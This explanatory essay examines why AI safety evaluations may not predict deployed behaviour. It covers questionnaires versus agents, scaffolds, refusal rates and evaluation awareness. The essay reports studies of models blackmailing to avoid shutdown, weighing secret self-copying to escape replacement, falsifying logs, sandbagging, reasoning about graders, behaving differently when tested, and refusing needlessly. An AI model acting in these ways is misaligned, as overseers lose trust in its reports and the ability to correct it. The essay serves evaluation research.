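- The grader applies the same standard, and makes the same errors, in both.

If a test leaves out a kind of input, the failure rate for that kind is missing from the sum. Suppose a developer tests a chat assistant only in English and finds 14 failures in 100,000 conversations, but a fifth of real conversations are in other languages. English then contributes about 11 failures per 100,000 real conversations, and the other languages could contribute anywhere from 0 to 20,000. A developer who reports 14 per 100,000 for all users is assuming that language doesn't affect the failure rate. If the model failed ten times as often outside English, the true figure would be about 39 per 100,000.

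If the developer ran just 300 prompts drawn at random from the conversations in other languages and saw no failures, the most failures those conversations could plausibly contribute would fall from 20,000 to about 200. Someone would also have to check the grader in those languages, because error rates measured on English replies may not hold for replies in Swahili.

A test can also cover every kind of input on the developer's list and still mispredict real use because the kinds are too broad. Suppose the ordinary prompts in the first example mix short questions and long conversations, and the model fails on 0.005% of the short questions and 0.055% of the long conversations. If nine in ten ordinary test prompts are short questions, the failure rate on ordinary prompts in the test is the 0.01% in the table. If real use is half short questions and half long conversations, the rate on ordinary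 prompts is 0.03% and the total is 34 in 100,000. The developer could fix this by splitting the ordinary prompts into two kinds, but each split leaves fewer test prompts of each kind and a wider margin of error.

The second condition, that the model behaves the same way in both settings, is harder to check. Small changes in the form of a question can break it. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can depend on whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended, and on the order of the options. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes another problem, contamination, in which test questions appear in a model's training data. The model may then score well because it was trained on the questions, although it would do worse on new ones of the same kind. A model may also detect that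 it is being tested and change its behaviour.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

### Can a questionnaire predict what an agent does?

Some tests ask a model what it would do, rather than giving it the chance to act as an agent does in real use. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise a common kind of chatbot test in which the tester describes a situation in a few sentences and the model judges an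 action or picks one from a list. In one example from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model is a babysitter and can either expose the child to something lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Choosing the second option shows that the model knows which answer people approve of, but it is weak evidence of how the model would behave with real responsibilities.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

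1. People use questionnaires to draw conclusions about broad propensities, such as how safe a model is across real deployments.
2. Such conclusions require construct validity, which means that a test measures the property it is said to measure. If a personality questionnaire measures extraversion, people with high scores should behave in a more outgoing way in daily life.
3. For a language model, the answers must therefore generalise to the model's behaviour inside a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent, and across the situations it will meet.
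4. Agents differ from bare models in their inputs, their possible actions, their interaction with the world and their internal processing, and these differences appear to affect behaviour.
5. Without direct evidence that a questionnaire predicts what agents do, its score should not count as a measure of their safety.

The first premise is true of many questionnaires but not all. TrustLLM, for example, describes itself as a comprehensive study of trustworthiness. But a researcher who only wants to know whether a model can predict people's moral judgements makes no claim about its behaviour, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young exempt this use from their criticism. The second premise is hard to dispute, since a safety score unconnected with behaviour would be useless to anyone deploying a model.

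The third premise is hard to satisfy, because companies put the same model into many different scaffolds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on this problem and say less about generalising across situations, which is difficult for almost any test.

A comparison between two versions of one situation is meant to support the fourth premise. In the questionnaire version, a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it has the chance to copy itself secretly. The tester then asks whether it would. In the agent version, the model receives a workspace containing chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email announcing an update to a new model. Nobody points out that the email matters or suggests copying anything. To misbehave, the agent would have to work out why the email matters, think of copying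 itself and carry out the several steps involved. The questionnaire explains the situation, names the action and requires only an answer. It also draws attention to the moral choice.

An agent sees the results of its actions and can change its plan, whereas a questionnaire usually ends after one answer. Scaffolds may add memory and prompt the model to plan, which changes how it reasons about a task. A sequence of steps can be harmful even when each step looks harmless, so a grader who reads them one at a time could miss the harm.

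The most relevant evidence comes from studies that directly compare chat with agentic work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests as agents, even when nobody tried to bypass their safety training. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. We would expect results like these if the fourth premise is right.

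Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a simple scaffold that raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This is a gain in capability, which can raise a misbehaviour rate without any change in propensity. They also cite a study in which agents from all the leading providers resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. The study shows what agents can do in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, but showing that a questionnaire would have missed the problem would require questionnaire answers from the same models.

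They also point out that models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. They reason that if a model says it would copy itself when asked one way and says it wouldn't when asked another, one of the answers must be false. That doesn't follow for a system that draws its answers at random. A model that would copy itself half the time could give both answers, and neither would be a clear mistake. The better test is whether the share of "yes" answers matches the share of cases in which the agent copies itself. A match is less likely when rewording changes the answers, because the share of "yes" answers then depends on which wording the tester chose.

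A questionnaire can be useful without reproducing an agent's behaviour. If the models with the worst scores also tend to make the worst agents, a buyer can use the scores to choose between models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* offers some support for using tests this way, since models that scored better on one of its safety evaluations tended to do better in production, even though misbehaviour rates differed between the two settings. But that evaluation recorded what agents did. Questionnaires are further removed from real use, so their scores may not rank agents as well.

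Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young allow for this reply. They call their evidence preliminary and treat whether results generalise to agents as an open empirical question. They also accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be valid for a model that people use only in chat, where the model's only behaviour is to answer in text. In their view, anyone who uses a questionnaire to judge agents has to show that it works.

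One way to check whether a test detects misbehaviour is to run it on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. If the test gives these models bad scores across a range of scaffolds and situations, researchers can conclude that it detects the behaviour at least sometimes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend adding models whose good or bad behaviour arose naturally. The good models are important because a test that flags nine out of ten bad models is not much use if it also flags nine out of ten good ones. They acknowledge that even a test that separates the two groups may miss a model that hides its misbehaviour when there are signs of a test.

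For now, they recommend giving agents real opportunities to misbehave in realistic but contained environments. They consider AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, a clear improvement because it uses scaffolds, though its construct validity is also unproven. Such tests take more work to build and grade than questionnaires, and they cannot cover every scaffold customers will write.

### The same model in different software

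Anthropic tells developers on its engineering pages that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness (another word for scaffold) together. Testers can easily lose track of what they are measuring, even with a well-known model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Automatic classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering, and flagged prompts never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Through the programming interface, which most evaluators used, a flagged prompt led to a refusal unless the evaluator had switched on a fallback to Opus 4.8.

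The same prompt could therefore produce an answer in the app and a refusal through the interface, without reaching Claude Fable 5 in either case. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had graded. Another version of the article, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, describes evaluators comparing Claude Fable 5 with other models twice, once on tasks it had completed alone and once with Opus 4.8's contributions included.

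A safety test does not isolate the behaviour of Claude Fable 5 on flagged topics, whether testers exclude the flagged prompts or include them. If they exclude them, they remove some of the inputs on which misbehaviour would be most serious. If they include them, the score also reflects the classifiers and Opus 4.8. A customer may need the score that includes flagged prompts, provided that the customer accesses the model by the same route as the tester.

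A small experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that the same scaffold can affect models differently. Instructions to help users check an answer worked on Claude Opus 4.7 but not on GPT-4o. The third model, Llama-4-Scout, got its highest score as a plain chatbot without the added instructions, although its scores varied so little that chance could explain the differences. If scaffolds do affect models differently, a developer with ten models and ten scaffolds can't reliably predict all 100 combinations by measuring 20 separate effects and adding them up.

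Vishwarupe and colleagues also audited 16 benchmarks to see whether existing tests would detect such differences. Two trained coders read each benchmark's documentation and rated it 0, 1 or 2 on eight aspects of interaction, including clarifying vague requests, remembering what a user said earlier and repairing misunderstandings. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model helps users check its answers. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's policies, scored above 0 for measuring whether users can steer how the model works, and it scored 1. The coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

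The audit also shows that using real data is not enough to make a test realistic. WildBench draws on more than a million logged conversations between users and chatbots and includes histories of up to five turns, but it scores only single responses. Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, received some credit on four of the eight aspects. Arena-Hard, which reuses a selection of the Arena's prompts, received credit on only one. A benchmark's scoring method can therefore discard information that the original data contained.

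The audit has limits as evidence about safety. Its eight aspects come mostly from research on how people work with computers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a list drawn from other safety research would reveal different gaps. Their 16 benchmarks include several tests of general ability or instruction-following, but not AgentHarm or similar tests of harmful behaviour by agents. The coders also ran no models and only examined what the benchmarks measure, so the audit cannot show that models with high benchmark scores behave badly in use.

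Companies already study their products through usage data and trials that compare two versions. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the resulting measures, such as clicks, speed and completed tasks, show whether a product meets the company's goals. A task may count as completed even if the user accepted a wrong answer without checking it. The researchers propose that developers publish a profile with separate results for the model, its interactions and the effect of different scaffolds, and state which configurations the evidence covers.

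Testing whole systems makes results more relevant but also less stable. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result. A developer who tests the full application may therefore need more runs to get an equally precise estimate.

### Longer conversations

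Many tests grade the reply to a single message, but real conversations can be much longer. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well but respond inappropriately by the fifth, because people can work towards a harmful request gradually.

Each reply in a conversation is another chance to fail, so a higher failure rate in longer conversations does not prove that safeguards weaken. If a model has a 3% chance of failing at each reply, independently of the others, about 26% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one failure, even though the model is no more likely to fail at the tenth reply than at the first. To find out whether safeguards weaken during a conversation, a tester can measure how often the next reply fails in conversations that have had no failure so far. The failures are simply accumulating if this rate stays near 3%, but a rise means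 that something about the later stages of a conversation makes the model less safe.

The rate of misbehaviour per reply probably changes during a conversation, because a model bases each reply on everything said so far, including its own replies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models are less reliable over long interactions, partly because they make more mistakes when their previous replies contain errors. They also note that a model that has started to produce forbidden material usually continues. Failures of this kind cluster in some conversations, so a calculation that treats replies as independent would overstate the number of conversations with at least one failure.

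Later messages can also change the meaning of earlier ones. In an Anthropic example reported by Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest that the user wants to target vulnerable people. A grader who sees only one reply cannot recognise this.

For this reason, Anthropic recommends grading the whole conversation and failing the model if any reply is inappropriate. It has a second model play the user, so that each question can depend on the previous answers. This is closer to real use than a fixed script, which asks the same questions whatever the model replies. But the simulated user may be more persistent or more articulate than real people, in which case the test measures how the model behaves with that simulated user rather than with real people.

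When testers grade whole conversations, the misbehaviour rate also depends on how long those conversations are, so two companies could report different rates for identical models. Comparing these rates, or applying them to a product, requires knowing how long the test conversations were and how long real ones tend to be.

### Why refusal rates can misstate safety

A test can predict a rate accurately and still mislead people if it counts the wrong thing. Refusal rates are a common example, because a refusal is not always the safe response. They are easy to collect, since a grader only has to recognise whether the model declined, and they may well be similar in a test and in real use.

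Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. The company points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built". Some users ask for something harmful, such as ways to injure themselves. Others ask a reasonable question but could be hurt by a bad answer, such as the wrong dose of a drug. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the second group of users needs correct information.

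Suppose a model refuses to engage in any of 100 test conversations with people who mention suicide. Its refusal rate is 100%, but it has offered no support and directed nobody to human help. Ryan reports that Anthropic regards this as a failure. In biology and cybersecurity, the company wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold the operational details that would enable harm. A model behaves well if it explains how to protect a network and leaves out instructions for attacking one, but a grader looking only for refusals would mark it down.

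Anthropic sells access to its models, and customers dislike needless refusals, so it has a commercial reason to prefer this standard. Its point about people in crisis is still sound, and also applies to any other request where not answering can do harm.

Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic likewise asks researchers who study how AI affects users to treat both harm and excessive refusal as failures, and to state in advance what counts as a pass or a fail.

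The rates of harmful compliance and needless refusal need to be read together, because a developer can reduce the first by making a model more cautious about everything, without improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose 1% of requests on some topic are harmful. A new version of a model complies with 2% of these instead of 4%, but refuses 2% of the harmless requests instead of 1%. In 100,000 requests, it gives 20 fewer harmful answers and makes 990 more needless refusals. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each mistake is, which the rates don't measure. It may be an improvement if the harmful answers would have helped someone build a weapon, but it probably isn't if they would have caused mild offence. If both rates had fallen and the individual mistakes had not become more serious, the new version would be better on this topic however one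 weighed the two kinds of mistake.

The mix of requests matters here too, as in the first example. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, harmful compliance would fall by two points and needless refusals would rise by one, so the new version would look clearly better. In real use, where 99% of the requests are harmless, the new version makes far more mistakes in total than the old one.

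Whether an answer was appropriate is a better standard than whether the model refused, but it is harder to grade. Anthropic recommends that subject specialists, such as psychologists or biologists, help define a good response and that developers check AI graders against human experts. According to Business Standard, an AI grader may pass a harmful answer because it contains a warning, and may favour longer answers or models from its own maker. Such biases can distort comparisons between configurations. For example, if a developer changes the system prompt so that a model writes longer replies, a grader biased towards length may rate the model as safer when only the length has changed.

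Anthropic also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests that try to show what caused a change. To show that new safety training reduced misbehaviour, a developer has to compare the model before and after the training with the same prompts, configuration and grader. If the developer also changed the system prompt, the difference in scores could come from either change. Anthropic therefore asks developers to document the configuration and report statistical uncertainty, so that others can repeat the test and judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

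## What changes when a model recognises a test?

Reweighting a test result gives the right rate only if the model behaves the same way in the test and in real use, and a model that recognises the test may not. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", but they use the term for at least four different things, and a model can show one without the others.

Suppose an agent is clearing disk space and finds a warning not to delete a certain backup. If someone later shows it the transcript and asks whether this was a test or real work, it may answer correctly. Even when nobody asks, its activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, may differ between tests and real work. It may write that the situation looks like a test in its chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they act. Or it may keep the backup only because it suspects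 a test.

| What researchers measure | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Whether the model can tell when asked | They show it transcripts of tests and of real use and ask which is which |
| Whether it represents the difference internally | They check whether a simple calculation on its activations separates the two |
| Whether it mentions a test unprompted | A person or another model searches its reasoning and answers for such remarks |
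| Whether it acts differently | They change what the model believes, or what they tell it, and compare its behaviour on the same task |

Only a change in behaviour can make a measured misbehaviour rate wrong. Suppose a model believes it is in a test in a share h of test cases and, mistakenly, in a share f of real ones. It misbehaves at rate a when it believes this and at rate b when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

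test rate − real rate = (h − f) × (a − b)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of tests (h) and 10% of real use (f). If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise, its rate of misbehaviour is 1.8% in the test and 4.6% in real use. If the 1% and 5% are swapped, the rate is 4.2% in the test and 1.4% in real use. Both directions are plausible. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. If suspicion doesn't change the model's behaviour, the test is accurate, however good the model is at spotting tests.

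### How well models tell tests from real use

Needham and colleagues were the first to measure this ability systematically, in 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and real use and between chats and agent tasks. They showed each transcript to nine models and asked, in five wordings, whether it came from a test.

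The answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents' work. On chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77. Two human reviewers were almost perfect on agents' work but scored 0.81 on chats.

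All the models guessed "test" too often. So f in the formula above is not zero, and whatever effect awareness has on a model's behaviour also occurs in some real conversations. The models' explanations for their answers also showed that the question itself could make them suspect a test. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise tests once someone has raised the possibility, but it may recognise fewer unprompted.

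Li and colleagues updated the method with 746 transcripts, including some from tests that companies use in their current system cards. Twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

Li and colleagues also found two ways in which such scores can go wrong. One is the choice of questions. Needham and colleagues had picked five questions for their performance and cost on one model, GPT-4.1, and used them for every model. When Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model from a pool of 20, scores rose by up to 0.08, so a model may look unaware only because it was asked the wrong question. They chose the questions using a fifth of the transcripts and measured the gain on others, so it doesn't simply come from picking favourable questions after the fact.

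The other problem is that a judge's verdict depends partly on the style of the model that wrote the transcript. The researchers took real coding sessions by six models and had each model judge sessions by all six, with about 50 sessions for each pairing of judge and writer. Every judge rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. On average, the judges wrongly called 41% of its sessions tests, compared with 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models. The writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores. A researcher who took all the examples of real use from Claude Opus 4.5 would therefore make every judge look better at detecting tests than it is, and an uneven mixture of writers can change the ranking of the judges.

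The mix of transcripts in the collection may also raise the scores a little. Chats make up 76% of its test transcripts but only 56% of its real ones, so a judge that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60 without using anything else in the transcripts.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined that kind of shortcut in 37 openly available models from seven families. The researchers first gave the models 500 of the chats that Needham and colleagues had collected. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, at the bottom of the range that the best commercial models had reached on chats in 2025. Instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. A tenfold increase in size added only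 about 0.07, and letting a model reason first made no reliable difference.

The next experiment used 5,733 prompts in which form and purpose varied separately, so that some prompts from real use had the layout of a benchmark and some test prompts were casually worded. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma2-9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing, because it classified nearly every prompt with a benchmark's layout as a test. Much of these smaller models' apparent awareness of tests was therefore recognition of a format.

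Whether a model has any notion of being tested matters more for judging whether it understands its situation than for measuring its misbehaviour rate accurately. If the model behaves more carefully whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark question, the rate from benchmark questions will be too low either way.

### Why silence does not show that a model is unaware

The easiest way to look for awareness is to check whether a model writes that it is being tested. Some models often do. Li and colleagues cite a report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one set of tests, and another that the rate of such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. But they treat these remarks as a lower bound on awareness, because a chain of thought may leave out some of what influenced the answer. Models that don't reason before answering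 also mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet don't obviously behave as though they were unaware.

To compare what models write with what they represent internally, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

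v = average over pairs of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

This gives a direction, v, in activation space, and the researchers call it a probe. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations point along v. A low score means that the model's activations resemble those it has on tests. For every model, the probe separated real conversations from questions in MASK, a test of honesty, with an AUROC above 0.7.

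That figure is for the layer where the probe worked best. At several other layers, particularly in the Olmo models, the probe did worse than chance. The real conversations and the MASK questions also differ in style and subject, so the probe may partly detect those differences. A randomly chosen direction did not separate the prompts in the same way, so an arbitrary direction probably would not have worked, but a direction that tracks format could still pass this check.

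The models hardly ever mentioned a test. GPT-5.4 scored 3,000 answers from each model for signs of awareness, and the share scoring above zero ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B. These shares may be too low, because the grader had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt.

Heidari and colleagues then found that the prompts the probe scored as most test-like were mostly not the ones that drew remarks about testing from the models. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and for four of the six models it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction. This result alone can't show whether the models represent a difference that they don't write about or the probe picks up something other than awareness of a test.

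An intervention gives some support to the first explanation by showing that the direction can affect what a model writes about tests. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards the "AI evaluator" side while it was writing, remarks about testing increased by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the other way did not reliably reduce the remarks, because there were so few to begin with. The researchers measured only what the models wrote, so these experiments don't show whether the same push would change how often a model misbehaves.

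Nayan and colleagues also found that probes on models' activations still separated test prompts from non-test prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, after the prompts were reworded so that the models' own answers about being tested fell below chance. Across their experiments, only one of 15 correlations between pairs of awareness measures was significant, a strong negative one between detecting tests and resisting the effects of how a request is framed. A model's score on one measure is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

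Companies already face this problem with their newest models. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of test awareness than its predecessor, and thezvi concludes that future versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. The increase doesn't establish this, because the model may recognise more tests or may only mention them more often. But runs in which a model doesn't mention being tested can't rule out his conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge one advanced model's alignment because the model spoke of being tested so often.

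### What happens when researchers change a model's belief

If a model behaves better in the runs where it mentions a test, its belief that it is being tested may be the cause. But the most obviously artificial scenarios may also be the easiest to behave well in. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the belief while keeping the task the same.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, did this with OpenAI in 2025. They built 26 tests of covert actions, such as lying, sabotage and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, so the researchers altered its stated awareness of being tested and measured how often it acted covertly. It did so less often when made aware of a test and more often when made unaware. As in the first case in the example above, the test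 makes the model look safer than it is. In the same project, a new training method cut o3's covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%. If the training also made the model more likely to suspect a test, some of that improvement would disappear in real use.

Researchers can also change a model's activations instead of the text. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum thread, includes a passage from one of Anthropic's system cards about such an experiment on a Claude model. Anthropic suppressed several internal directions associated with awareness of tests. Suppressing the one that distinguished testing from conversation moderately increased misbehaviour and made the model remark less often on being tested. The model then misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 normally do, but less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the other test-awareness directions had much smaller effects, as did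 suppressing random ones. A tester who had tried only one of those other test-awareness directions might have concluded that awareness of tests hardly affected the model's behaviour.

A cruder method is to tell the model what kind of situation it is in. Nayan and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to 35 open models, with and without an added sentence describing the situation. Without it, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the sentence stated that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real.

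If models just behaved better in tests, these two sentences should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both made the models more careful by suggesting that the answer mattered. The result is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' summary, which treats good behaviour in a test as an upper limit on good behaviour in deployment. Here, a reminder that the situation was real made the models safer. But a model may not believe such a reminder, and a real user would have no reason to write one.

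Most of the effects in this experiment were small. Of 140 comparisons between a model's behaviour with and without an added framing, 21 were statistically significant. The largest increase was in Qwen2-7B, whose compliance rate rose by 30 percentage points when the prompt called the situation hypothetical, but the average across all the models barely changed. When the researchers identified refusals by keyword search instead of having a model read the answers, only one of the 140 effects was significant.

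One small reasoning model also received 2,587 pairs of matched prompts, with the task presented as real in one and hypothetical in the other. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% in the hypothetical version, but compliance stayed almost the same, at 11.2% and 11.4%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. An evaluator could therefore report a clear loss of safety by counting only refusals, or no effect by counting only compliance.

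In an experiment at Anthropic, a model misbehaved much more when it believed it was being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude on the most badly designed training tasks they could find, which rewarded cheating. Outside of hacking, benchmarks and grading, this model was no worse than the ordinary version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible in its environment. An evaluation with an obvious grader would therefore overstate how often this model misbehaves with ordinary users, while an evaluation without one would miss what it does in real jobs where its work is scored. Because the training was deliberately extreme, the experiment shows what flawed training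 can produce but not how common the result is.

### Reasoning about the grader

A model can reason about its grader without deciding whether it is in a test. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge that a player has but their character doesn't. An agent is metagaming if it follows a user's instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying, whether the session is a test or real work. The agent may also be wrong about what the grader rewards.

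OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks this reasoning through part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were about alignment. Such remarks stayed at zero on capability tests, but the wider category of metagaming increased on both kinds of test. In one scenario, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase.

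How often a model mentions being evaluated can depend on the test's incentives. In one test, the model learned that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and it mentioned being evaluated more often as training went on. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a low score would block deployment, there was no such increase, although the model recognised in both versions that it was being evaluated. The rate of such remarks in one test therefore can't be taken as the model's rate in general.

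Metagaming did not have a consistent relationship with misbehaviour either. OpenAI compared o3 at the end of this stage with the version it released after further training:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid an unwanted consequence | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

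On a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The results for the falsified logs may be a real success, but OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Training directly against written remarks about the grader could make this problem worse by teaching the model to avoid detection.

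A model's choice of words can also make its references to being tested hard to count. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. The researchers noticed this only through extensive manual reading, and a monitor that searched for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed these references.

Metagaming also occurs in real use, but estimates of how often vary enormously. OpenAI confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Infobae reports much higher rates from Hsu and Arnesen's study of six models, which wrote that they were being evaluated in 4.6% to 23.5% of real Codex cases. The studies used different models and ways of counting, and Hsu and Arnesen's looked at moments when an agent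 had to respond to something like a warning, which may well make a model suspect a test. A developer who quotes one of these rates should state which moments it covers.

### Six models and a test of respecting warnings

Hsu and Arnesen's study is the most direct comparison of tests and real use. In the test, an agent working on a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle that may be important for safety, and succeeds if it responds appropriately. The researchers also searched anonymised records of real Codex sessions for decisions that depended on a similar distinction. They call the difference between the two success rates the behaviour gap.

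All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. They also mentioned an evaluation far more often there, in 57.0% to 83.7% of runs. Their success varied with what they thought the test was for, which suggests that the lower scores may be due to wrong guesses about its purpose rather than to awareness itself making the models less careful. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1%.

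In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a file, hoping the model will obey them as if they came from its user. A genuine warning in a file can look much the same, because it also gives instructions that didn't come from the user. An agent that expects an injection test may therefore ignore the warning, thinking that this is the right way to resist an attack.

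These percentages alone don't prove that the guess caused the failure, because some warnings may have looked more like attacks, and agents might have ignored those whatever they guessed. To test this, the researchers varied what they told the agents. Telling them the correct purpose of the test raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it substantially. Telling them only that they were being evaluated produced no significant change.

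The experiment is good evidence that the supposed purpose of an evaluation matters, but weaker evidence that awareness without a purpose has no effect. The models already mentioned an evaluation in more than half of the runs, so in many runs the statement added no information. It could change the models' belief only in the remaining runs, and in some of those they may have recognised the evaluation without saying so.

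Differences in how often models guess a test's purpose correctly could change their scores substantially. Suppose every run contains one of the two guesses, and that success is 61.3% with the right one and 22.8% with the wrong one. A model that guesses right in 40% of its runs would score 38.2%, and one that guesses right in 80% would score 53.6%. The second model would look 15 points safer, although the two respond identically once they have made the same guess. This advantage might vanish in real use, where there is usually no test to guess about. The largest gaps in the study did occur in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

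The finding also gives a reason to change the formula from the start of this section, which treats belief in a test as yes or no. A model that suspects a test of obedience may do the opposite of one that suspects a test of scepticism, so the bias of a test depends on how often the model makes each guess and what it then does. This may help to reconcile the study with the experiments on o3, in which awareness reduced misbehaviour. In those experiments, the model had identified a test of alignment, and it was usually clear what good behaviour would be.

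The test still partly predicted the ranking in production, which is possible because a ranking depends only on differences:

difference in test = difference in production − difference in gaps

If recognising a test lowered every model's score by 20 points, the scores would be wrong but the ranking would be correct. In the study, however, the gap between real and test performance differed between models by up to 27.2 points, so the ranking could be wrong too. For example, a model that succeeds in 95% of real cases and has a gap of 30 points would score 65% in the test, while one that succeeds in 85% and has a gap of 12 would score 73%. A buyer who trusted the test would choose the worse model. Two models can only swap ranks like this when the difference between their gaps is larger than the real difference in their performance. The ranking is therefore least reliable for models that perform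 similarly in real use, which is where a buyer most needs help.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the cases are only approximately matched. If the warnings in Codex sessions were clearer or less tempting to ignore than those in the test, models would do better in production even if they never suspected they were being tested. The intervention shows that what a model supposes the purpose to be can change its results within the test, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap this explains.

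### Making tests harder to recognise

Developers can try to remove the clues that reveal a test. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from transcripts of real work inside the company and gives them realistic infrastructure. OpenAI also thinks its tests must become more realistic to stay informative as models improve.

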